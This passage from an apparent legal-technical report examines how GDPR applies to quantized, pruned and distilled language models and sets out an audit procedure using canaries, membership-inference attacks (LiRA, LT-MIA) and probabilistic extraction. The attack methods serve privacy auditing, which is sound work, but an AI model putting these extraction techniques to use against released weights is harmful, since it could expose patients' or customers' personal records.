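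Publishing the student weakens this argument, because the firm then has to consider everyone who might download it. A plumber or neighbour who knows about the burst pipe may recognise the customer. Under the draft guidelines, if a recipient is reasonably likely to pass the data to someone who may be able to identify the person, the data is personal for that transfer and indirectly for the sender too. VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data*, a law firm's analysis, similarly treats the prompt as the means of identification, so whether the data is personal depends on whether people are likely to use such a prompt in a given application.

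The European Commission tried to change the definition of personal data in November 2025, as part of a reform package called the Digital Omnibus. White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that, under the amendment, data that could be used to identify someone would not necessarily have been personal. The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor objected, and the supervisor warned that the change would significantly narrow the concept of personal data.

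Member states also opposed the Commission's narrower definition. On 21 October 2026 they agreed a negotiating position, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), that keeps the existing definition and adds standards for coded data. The European Parliament had not yet agreed its own position, and its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments on privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026). Campaigners were still lobbying lawmakers over the package on 19 November, when the French human rights league published a joint appeal, LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026). Developers therefore can't rely on the narrower definition.

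### Whether an erasure request stops at the teacher

The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances, for example when an organisation has processed it unlawfully. The right applies to the data regardless of which model holds it. If a customer validly asks the insurance firm to erase her letters, and the student model can still reproduce one, her request covers the student as well as the teacher. The request does not cover the student if it is anonymous, but the firm must be able to show that it is.

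HmbBfDI, by contrast, holds that models store no personal data, so under its position a customer cannot demand erasure from the teacher or the student. She can still demand erasure of a chatbot's inputs and outputs, whichever model the chatbot uses. A firm that stops handling her requests after switching to the small model would be wrong under both views.

If the firm retrains the teacher without the customer's letters, the existing student and the existing 4-bit copies of both models keep whatever they learned from those letters. The firm would have to delete and remake each version that still holds her data. Rounding can also bring back text that a developer has made a model unlearn, so the firm can't assume that a 4-bit copy of an edited model satisfies her request.

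Other organisations may have copies too. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, an organisation that erases someone's data must tell every recipient of the data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The EDPB notes that this duty may apply when a developer has passed a model to another company. The firm can easily notify five brokers to whom it licensed the student, but if it published the weights, it may not know who downloaded them or who has since made further versions. CNIL has published a demonstration tool that traces how open models descend from one another, partly to help people exercise their rights over those models.

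Under the EDPB's opinion, regulators can also order deletion without a request. They can make a developer erase the unlawfully processed part of a dataset or, where that is impossible and the order would be proportionate, the whole dataset or the model. They can weigh the risk to people, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of data, the cost and technical difficulty of a remedy, and whether retraining would fix the problem. A developer has a weaker objection on cost for a small student than for a large teacher, because remaking the student takes much less compute.

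### Whether unlawful training affects later models

Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) says that if a company uses a model that someone else trained unlawfully, the breach belongs to the developer alone and does not make the company's use unlawful. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) says that whether the use is lawful depends on whether personal data remains in the model and on who uses it.

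| Personal data in the model | User | Effect of the unlawful training |
|---|---|---|
| Remains | The original developer | Regulators decide case by case; an order to delete the data also stops its later use |
| Remains | Another organisation | That organisation must have checked, as far as appropriate, that the training was lawful |
| Made anonymous | Anyone | None on the model's operation, though regulators can still act against the original training |

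The opinion describes a single model passing from developer to user, so it has to be extended to cover derived models. A 4-bit copy of an unlawfully trained model should usually be treated like the original, because rounding leaves much of the memorized data in place. A student trained on the same private records may contain some of them, and distilling on those records is a new use of the data that needs its own legal basis. For a student trained on other text, the effect of the original model's unlawful training depends on whether the student itself is anonymous.

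If personal data remains, the breach also counts against any organisation that relies on "legitimate interests". This legal basis permits some uses of personal data without consent, unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh the organisation's. Filters and access limits that the organisation cannot remove may count in its favour.

The organisation should check where the data came from, whether it came from a data breach, and whether a court or regulator has already found the training unlawful. How thorough the checks must be depends on the risk to the people in the training data. The law firm Simmons & Simmons warns in *Do LLMs actually store data?* that these checks would take considerable effort. They are harder still for a company that downloads a 4-bit copy of a distilled model, since it may have to trace the work of three developers. A declaration of conformity under the EU's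 AI Act is relevant but not conclusive. National law can be stricter. For example, the EDPB cites an Italian rule that forbids any use of unlawfully processed data.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies to delete models as well as data. Its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, required the company to delete models and algorithms "developed in whole or in part using" its users' biometric information. Its 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid required the company to delete customer images and "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom", and to instruct third parties to do the same.

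Neither phrase mentions distillation, but the Rite Aid wording seems broad enough to cover it, since a student derives from its teacher and the teacher from the images. The Everalbum wording is less clear about a student trained only on a teacher's answers to other photographs. The FTC could argue that the company used the biometric data to develop the student, because the student could not have been made without the teacher. Both cases ended in settlements, so neither produced a court ruling on the point. The orders depend on how a company made a model, so a student that passed every privacy test could still fall under one.

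Courts have also disagreed about whether a model can contain a copy of a copyrighted work. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, decided in November 2025, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models contained copies of German song lyrics because the models had memorized the lyrics and could reproduce them. The same month, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the English High Court held that an image model was not an "infringing copy" because its weights did not store the photographs it was trained on. The Munich judgment was open to appeal, and Getty obtained permission to appeal the English one. Under the Munich court's reasoning, a quantized or distilled model that can still reproduce the lyrics would also contain a copy.

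### A hospital's distilled model

Attackers have identified a teacher model's training records through students trained on entirely separate data. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a teacher on the notes of 50,000 patients, distils it into a student using public medical articles and publishes the student's weights. The hospital cannot call the student anonymous just because the student never processed a patient's note.

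The hospital would first need to show that it was allowed to make the student. Anonymising personal data is itself a use of that data, so it needs a legal basis and, for health records, one of the GDPR's exceptions for sensitive data. The EDPB presumes that the basis for the earlier use still applies if the anonymisation is part of the same activity and serves the same purpose. A hospital that wrote its notes to treat patients can't assume that its original basis covers making a general medical model for release.

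The hospital would then have to show that the notes did not reach the student by another route. Some students start from a copy of their teacher's layers, which here would carry over weights shaped by the notes, so the student should start from weights that were never trained on them. The hospital should also check that the public articles do not include case reports about its own patients, that the teacher's generated text did not repeat any notes, and that nobody used the notes to calibrate or retrain the student.

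Because the hospital is publishing the weights, it has to consider many kinds of attackers, including relatives, colleagues, journalists and criminals. A patient's sister may know the date of an operation and the surgeon's name, so she could write a much better prompt than a stranger could. The EDPB cautions against assuming that nobody has a motive to try. The hospital's tests should therefore include prompts based on what such people know, run on the model itself without filters.

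The tests also need to cover membership, which would reveal a diagnosis if all the notes came from a single specialist clinic.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the risk be insignificant for every patient. Suppose the hospital tests 1,000 randomly chosen patients and recovers nothing. At 95% confidence, the attack could still work on up to about 0.3% of patients, or 150 of the 50,000. The people most at risk tend to be those with unusual records, whom a random sample can easily miss. The EDPB's comparison of versions with and without a person's data would test the risk to each patient, but the hospital cannot train a separate teacher and student for each one. It could instead train many shadow teachers and students, each pair on a random half of the patients, as in LiRA.

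Training the teacher with differential privacy would be stronger evidence, provided the guarantee counts all of a patient's notes as one record. The EDPB's opinion names differential privacy as a suitable technique but does not set a value for ε, so the hospital would still have to argue that the remaining risk is insignificant.

The hospital could make its task easier by giving the student model to one research institute instead of publishing it. If the institute works independently, whether the model is personal data for the institute depends on whether it could identify patients with the means it is reasonably likely to use. Secure storage and a lack of access to patient files would make identification less likely. A contract that forbids re-identification can support these measures but cannot replace them. The hospital itself would still have to treat the model as personal data if it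 could identify patients by comparing the outputs with its own files.

A model that is anonymous at release may also not stay anonymous. The EDPB recommends periodic reassessment because attacks improve and more outside information becomes available. If a new attack, or the later release of the teacher or another version, makes the risk significant, the student becomes personal data again, and the hospital can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

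If the hospital cannot show all this, it may still be able to use the student model lawfully if it treats the model as personal data, has a legal basis and limits access. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, it should not then call the model "anonymous" or "de-identified".

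## Auditing the version that is deployed

A privacy test on the insurance firm's 16-bit model does not show whether the 4-bit, pruned or distilled version the firm ships is private. Rounding can bring back text that unlearning suppressed, and retraining or distilling on the private records can add new leaks. Even when the data processing inequality applies, it compares only the best possible attacks, so a compressed copy may fail an auditor's weaker tests even if the original passed them.

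### The procedure

1. List every variant, meaning every version that the firm releases from one trained model. For each, record the compression method, its settings, the software version and any text the procedure used. If the firm publishes its weights, other people will make more variants. The French regulator's tracing tool, Genmod, could help the firm find them, and CNIL's *AI* (2026) announces an improved version.
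2. Before training, write canaries that resemble real letters, with an ordinary opening and a random detail such as a policy number. Toss a coin for each one to decide whether it goes into the training data. If the firm will distil the model, the canaries belong in the teacher's data.
3. Choose at random how often each planted canary appears, for example 1, 3, 10 or 30 times, and record the number. Spread the copies through training, because late placement raises the readings.
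4. Run the same prompts with the same decoding settings on the source and every variant. Test the files that customers will receive, and switch off output filters if the weights will be public.
5. Measure quality on the same versions, using perplexity on new letters and the tasks the product performs. Otherwise a broken model can look like a private one.
6. Attack each variant alone, then together with every other version that an outsider could obtain, since the *CompLeak* attack learned far more from an original and its compressed copy than from either one.
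7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 after any change of quantizer, including a change to its block size, calibration corpus or software.

The firm should also test real letters, because canaries only approximate them. If the model is a distilled student, the firm can choose the letters most worth testing with a classifier that predicts which passages the student will reproduce. A firm that has already trained its model can't add canaries to the training data, so it has to compare training letters with letters it held back at random.

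### Choosing the outside records

Membership inference compares training records with outside records, and any other difference between the two groups can look like a leak. Suppose a firm's training letters date from 2024 and its outside letters from 2026, when customers began asking about a new product. The firm's model predicts the newer letters less well, and a loss attack reaches an AUC of 0.78. The firm then runs the same attack on the base model, which trained on neither group, and gets 0.74, so most of the apparent leak came from the dates.

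The coin toss in step 2 prevents this. The canaries left out of training come from the same template as those included, so a model trained on neither group should score about 0.5. The firm can check a 4-bit variant the same way, by rounding the base model with the same quantizer and attacking the result.

Text written after the training data was collected is a more reasonable comparison for extraction than for membership inference. Models almost never complete 50 unseen tokens exactly, whatever the text's date, but a small shift in average loss can greatly change a membership score.

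In 2024, Duan and colleagues showed that existing attacks on language models did little better than guessing on pre-training data at scale, according to *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues, 2026). A firm that fine-tunes a model on its own letters can take little reassurance from that result, because attacks on fine-tuned models have become much stronger.

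Ilić and colleagues trained an attack called LT-MIA. They fine-tuned ten models on three collections of text, so they knew which texts each model had trained on. For every token, they recorded 154 numbers describing how the fine-tuned model's predictions differed from its base model's, and they trained a small classifier to recognise the pattern that training leaves. The classifier also worked on models and datasets that were not used to train it. The table gives average results for seven of these unseen models, all transformers, the standard design for language models.

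| Attack | AUC | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 0.622 | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| Loss compared with the base model | 0.760 | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| EZ-MIA, which uses tokens the model gets wrong | 0.887 | 23.0% | 6.1% |
| LT-MIA | 0.908 | 37.5% | 17.1% |

An auditor who ran only the loss attack would find about a tenth of the records that LT-MIA finds at a 1% false-positive rate.

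### Reporting the most exposed records

In the last two rows of the table, LT-MIA's AUC is only two points higher than EZ-MIA's, but at a 0.1% false-positive rate it identifies nearly three times as many training records. AUC averages over all false-positive rates and can obscure such differences, so an audit should report the true-positive rate at one or more low false-positive rates for every variant.

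Measuring a low false-positive rate requires many canaries that were left out of training. With 500 of them, a 1% rate means five are wrongly flagged as training data, which is just enough to set a threshold. A 0.1% rate would mean an average of only 0.5, so the firm would need several thousand left-out canaries to measure it.

The firm should also break the results down by repetition and type of letter, and check whether the same records stand out in each variant. 4-bit rounding could halve the overall rate but leave the same 20 customers exposed.

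### Probabilistic extraction

A test that uses greedy decoding can miss text that repeated sampling would recover. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring how many attempts an attacker would need to extract it.

The tester gives the model the whole passage and reads off the probability of each correct suffix token, given everything before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives p, the chance of producing the entire suffix in one attempt. By the earlier formula for repeated draws, an attacker who wants a chance P of seeing it at least once needs

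n ≥ log(1 − P) / log(1 − p) attempts.

This takes one pass through the model, with no need to generate thousands of samples.

In one example from Pythia 12B, the first 36 tokens of a 50-token suffix were each the model's top choice. The next correct token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different one and never returned to the original text. When given the correct token, the model again ranked every remaining token first. With random sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the full suffix. An attacker would need about 6 attempts on average, and 17 for a 95% chance of success.

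Suppose rounding to 4 bits cuts that probability tenfold, to 1.62%. A greedy test would fail to extract the text from either version, so it would show no difference between them. The calculation shows that an attacker would now need 184 attempts for a 95% chance of extracting the text. That is an improvement, but a small obstacle to anyone who has downloaded the weights.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues tested 10,000 Enron emails from the models' training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from Pythia 2.8B, while sampling could extract up to 9.04% given enough attempts. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. The sampling maximums depend on the sampling rule, which can never produce a suffix containing a token that isn't among the 40 most likely at its position. An attacker with the weights can remove that restriction.

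The decoding method can also change which model leaks more. Pythia 1B leaked more of the emails than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but fewer under sampling at every number of attempts. A firm that compared two quantizers using only greedy decoding could therefore choose the one that leaks more under sampling.

The greedy rate can overstate the risk for a service that limits queries. On Pythia 2.8B, an attacker needed more than 17 attempts per email before the share of emails they had at least a 50% chance of extracting matched the greedy rate. The firm should set the number of attempts, n, to the number of queries its service allows, and assume a very large n if it publishes the weights.

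With enough attempts, a model might produce a passage by luck. To check for this, the team ran the same calculation on 10,000 emails from a spam collection that the model had not trained on. With 500,000 attempts, 0.3% of these emails had at least a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the training emails. Luck is unlikely to explain a gap that large, although the comparison is imperfect because spam differs from office email. An insurance firm could use its left-out canaries as a fairer control, since a coin toss decides which canaries are left out.

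The shortcut works only for exact matches. A 50-token suffix has far too many near matches for a tester to add up all their probabilities, so a test for lightly altered copies has to use samples or approximations.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the firm tests 100 planted canaries on its 4-bit model and recovers none. If the attack works on a share q of such canaries, and each canary is an independent trial, the chance of recovering none of N is

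(1 − q)^N.

A standard 95% confidence interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so its upper end is the value of q at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

q = 1 − 0.025^(1/N).

For 100 canaries, that gives 3.6%. A one-sided limit puts the whole 5% on the upper side, so 0.05 replaces 0.025 and the result is slightly lower, close to 3/N. The 0.3% limit in the hospital example was one-sided.

| Canaries tested, none recovered | Upper end of the 95% interval | One-sided 95% limit |
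|---|---|---|
| 25 | 13.7% | 11.3% |
| 100 | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 0.3% |

If the firm's letters behaved exactly like the canaries, an attack that recovered none of 500 canaries could still recover up to about 70 of the 10,000 letters. To lower that limit to one letter in 10,000, the firm would need about 37,000 canaries, more than the number of letters.

Dividing the canaries into groups weakens the result for each group. With 25 canaries at each of four repetition levels, as in Kapelinski and Kreutz's study, a model that recites none at one level still has an upper limit of 13.7% for that level. A claim about what rounding removes also rests on a smaller sample, because only canaries that the 16-bit source recites can test it. If the source recites 30 of the 100 canaries and the 4-bit version recites none, the limit is based on those 30 and is 11.6%.

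These limits hold only for records like the canaries. They may not apply to the policy number of a customer who writes every month if each canary appeared only once, or to an unusual medical history if the canaries were random numbers. Canaries in one model also share a template and a training run, so they are not fully independent. Training the model again or rounding its weights differently could give a different result.

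The limits also hold only for the attacks the firm tried. For example, Kapelinski and Kreutz's simplified LiRA missed canaries that the model would output when prompted. An auditor should first run each attack on a model that certainly leaks, such as a copy trained on the canaries many more times. If the attack fails there, its failure on the released model is not evidence that the released model doesn't leak.

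### The cost of shadow models

The strongest membership attacks need many shadow models, and training each one takes about as much compute as training the model under test. In *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025) used 64 shadow models for each image classifier and 127 for each GPT-2 model. A firm that fine-tunes a model on 10,000 letters might be able to afford this, but a developer who trains a large model from scratch could not.

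The compute needed for an audit also depends on the kind of compression. Rounding a model takes little compute, so the firm can train one set of shadow models and round them with each quantizer it considers. If the firm retrains its model after pruning, it has to retrain every shadow model too. Distillation takes the most compute, since the firm has to train a separate shadow teacher for each shadow student.

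### Audits from a single training run

An audit can use less compute by training only one model and choosing at random which canaries to include in its training data. Preen and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, credit Steinke and colleagues (2023) with an audit of this type, in which a random subset of the data acts as the control group. The auditor guesses which canaries were included and may skip any they are unsure about.

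An audit with canaries can test a differential privacy claim. If ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attacker who starts at even odds can be at most 73% certain whether a given canary was in the training data. Suppose the auditor makes 100 guesses and gets 90 right. If the claim were true, that would happen less than once in 10,000 audits, so the true ε is almost certainly larger than 1.

This design suits compressed models because an auditor can reuse the same coin tosses to test every variant without more training. The privacy guarantee survives post-processing, so a successful attack on a 4-bit version made without private data also disproves the guarantee claimed for the 16-bit source.

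### Estimates without shadow models

*Order of Magnitude Speedups for LLM Membership Inference* (Zhang, Bertran and Roth, 2024) replaces shadow models with small models that predict how well the released model should score on a text it never trained on. These predictors are trained on records that the released model didn't train on. For each new record, they predict a score and a standard deviation, and the attack flags the record if its actual score is unusually high compared with that prediction.

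In the earlier LiRA example, models trained without a certain letter had an average loss of 2.6 on it, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The threshold for a 1% false-positive rate is 2.33 standard deviations below that average, or 2.13. The released model's loss of 2.1 is just below the threshold, so the attack flags the letter.

The attack used five predictors with 160 million parameters each. It matched or beat LiRA on fine-tuned models of up to 7 billion parameters, with as little as 6% of the compute. However, LiRA used only four shadow models in the test on Pythia 6.9B, far fewer than in a full-strength attack. Preen and Smith also warn that predictors of this kind may do poorly on unusual records, which are often the most exposed, because there are few similar texts to learn from.

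Dodd and colleagues estimate LiRA's success from the released model's losses on its training and test data. For language models, they use the AUC of the plain loss attack. Across five GPT-2 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, this AUC predicted LiRA's true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate with a typical error of 1.8 percentage points. That error is small for a model that leaks 20% of its records, but it could hide a serious problem in one that seems to leak 1%. The estimate also does not identify which records are exposed.

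Preen and Smith tried to estimate the risk from the weights alone. One of their measures is stable rank, the sum of a weight matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. Singular values describe how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions, so a matrix with singular values of 4, 2 and 2 has a stable rank of (16 + 4 + 4) / 16 = 1.5. A higher stable rank means the matrix spreads its effect over more directions.

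They trained 44 small networks on CIFAR-10 images and 44 on a table of numerical data, then attacked each with LiRA. On the images, stable rank had a correlation of 0.87 with LiRA's AUC but only 0.02 with its true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Stable rank could therefore be used to rank the networks by average leakage, but not to identify those that badly exposed a few records. A second weight statistic was somewhat better at predicting that true-positive rate, with a correlation of −0.55 on the images and −0.41 on the table.

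Using weight statistics as a shortcut for measuring memorization is especially risky with compressed models. Rounding, pruning and low-rank truncation all change the singular values directly, so a statistic based on those values can change even if the model has still memorized the same records.

| Method | Extra training | Tested on | Identifies exposed records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LT-MIA | One classifier, reusable on other models | Fine-tuned language models | Yes |
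| Small predictors (Zhang, Bertran and Roth) | A few small models per dataset | Fine-tuned language models | Yes |
| Loss statistics (Dodd and colleagues) | None | Image classifiers, GPT-2 and Pythia | No |
| Weight statistics (Preen and Smith) | None | Small image and tabular classifiers | No |

Nobody appears to have validated any of these four methods on quantized, pruned or distilled language models. Aubinais and colleagues have used LiRA on quantized versions of a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model, and prompting for canaries worked on 4-bit models in Kapelinski and Kreutz's study. A firm that wants to use one of the four methods instead of LiRA should first check that it ranks a small model and its compressed copies in the same order as LiRA.

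### Regulators' auditing tools

France's data protection authority, CNIL, has helped build an auditing tool that can load quantized models directly. CNIL announced the project in *PANAME* (2025) as a partnership with the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the government's digital regulation unit PEReN and a publicly funded privacy research programme. The partners wanted to help companies assess whether the GDPR applies to a model. Researchers had published many attacks, but the research was scattered, the code usually needed a lot of work before a company could use it, and there was no common standard.

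Lausson (2026) reports in *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA* that the partners published the first version of PANAME on 7 December 2026. The software is open source, and about thirty companies tried it before release. According to Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library*, it covers membership inference, training data reconstruction and the inference of personal attributes. An audit has five steps: connect the model, set up the dataset, run the attacks, calculate the risk and generate a report.

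PANAME can connect to models in GGUF, llama.cpp's file format, so the firm could test the same Q4_K_M file its customers download. The five steps don't include comparing versions, so the firm would have to run the tool on each variant and arrange any joint attack itself.

Strong attacks remain demanding to run even with the tool. CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026), the call for volunteer testers, explains that some attacks need shadow models. CNIL asks applicants whether they can supply these models and give access to logits, losses or gradients.

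The call also points out that an extraction test can count as processing personal data. Testers must have a legal basis, work in a secure environment, limit access and record what they do, and they must not use the results to make decisions about individuals. Canaries reduce this problem because the recovered text describes no real person.

*PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's auditing tool, which includes membership inference, extraction and reconstruction attacks. Preen and Smith ran their LiRA tests with SACRO-ML, a package for the secure facilities where researchers work on sensitive data. Before a model can leave such a facility, its owners must show that it does not disclose information about the people in its training data.

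PANAME's partners caution that a negative result cannot rule out a leak. A report from the tool can support a claim that a model is anonymous, but the firm should file it with the list of variants, the canary records, the settings of every test and the confidence limits.
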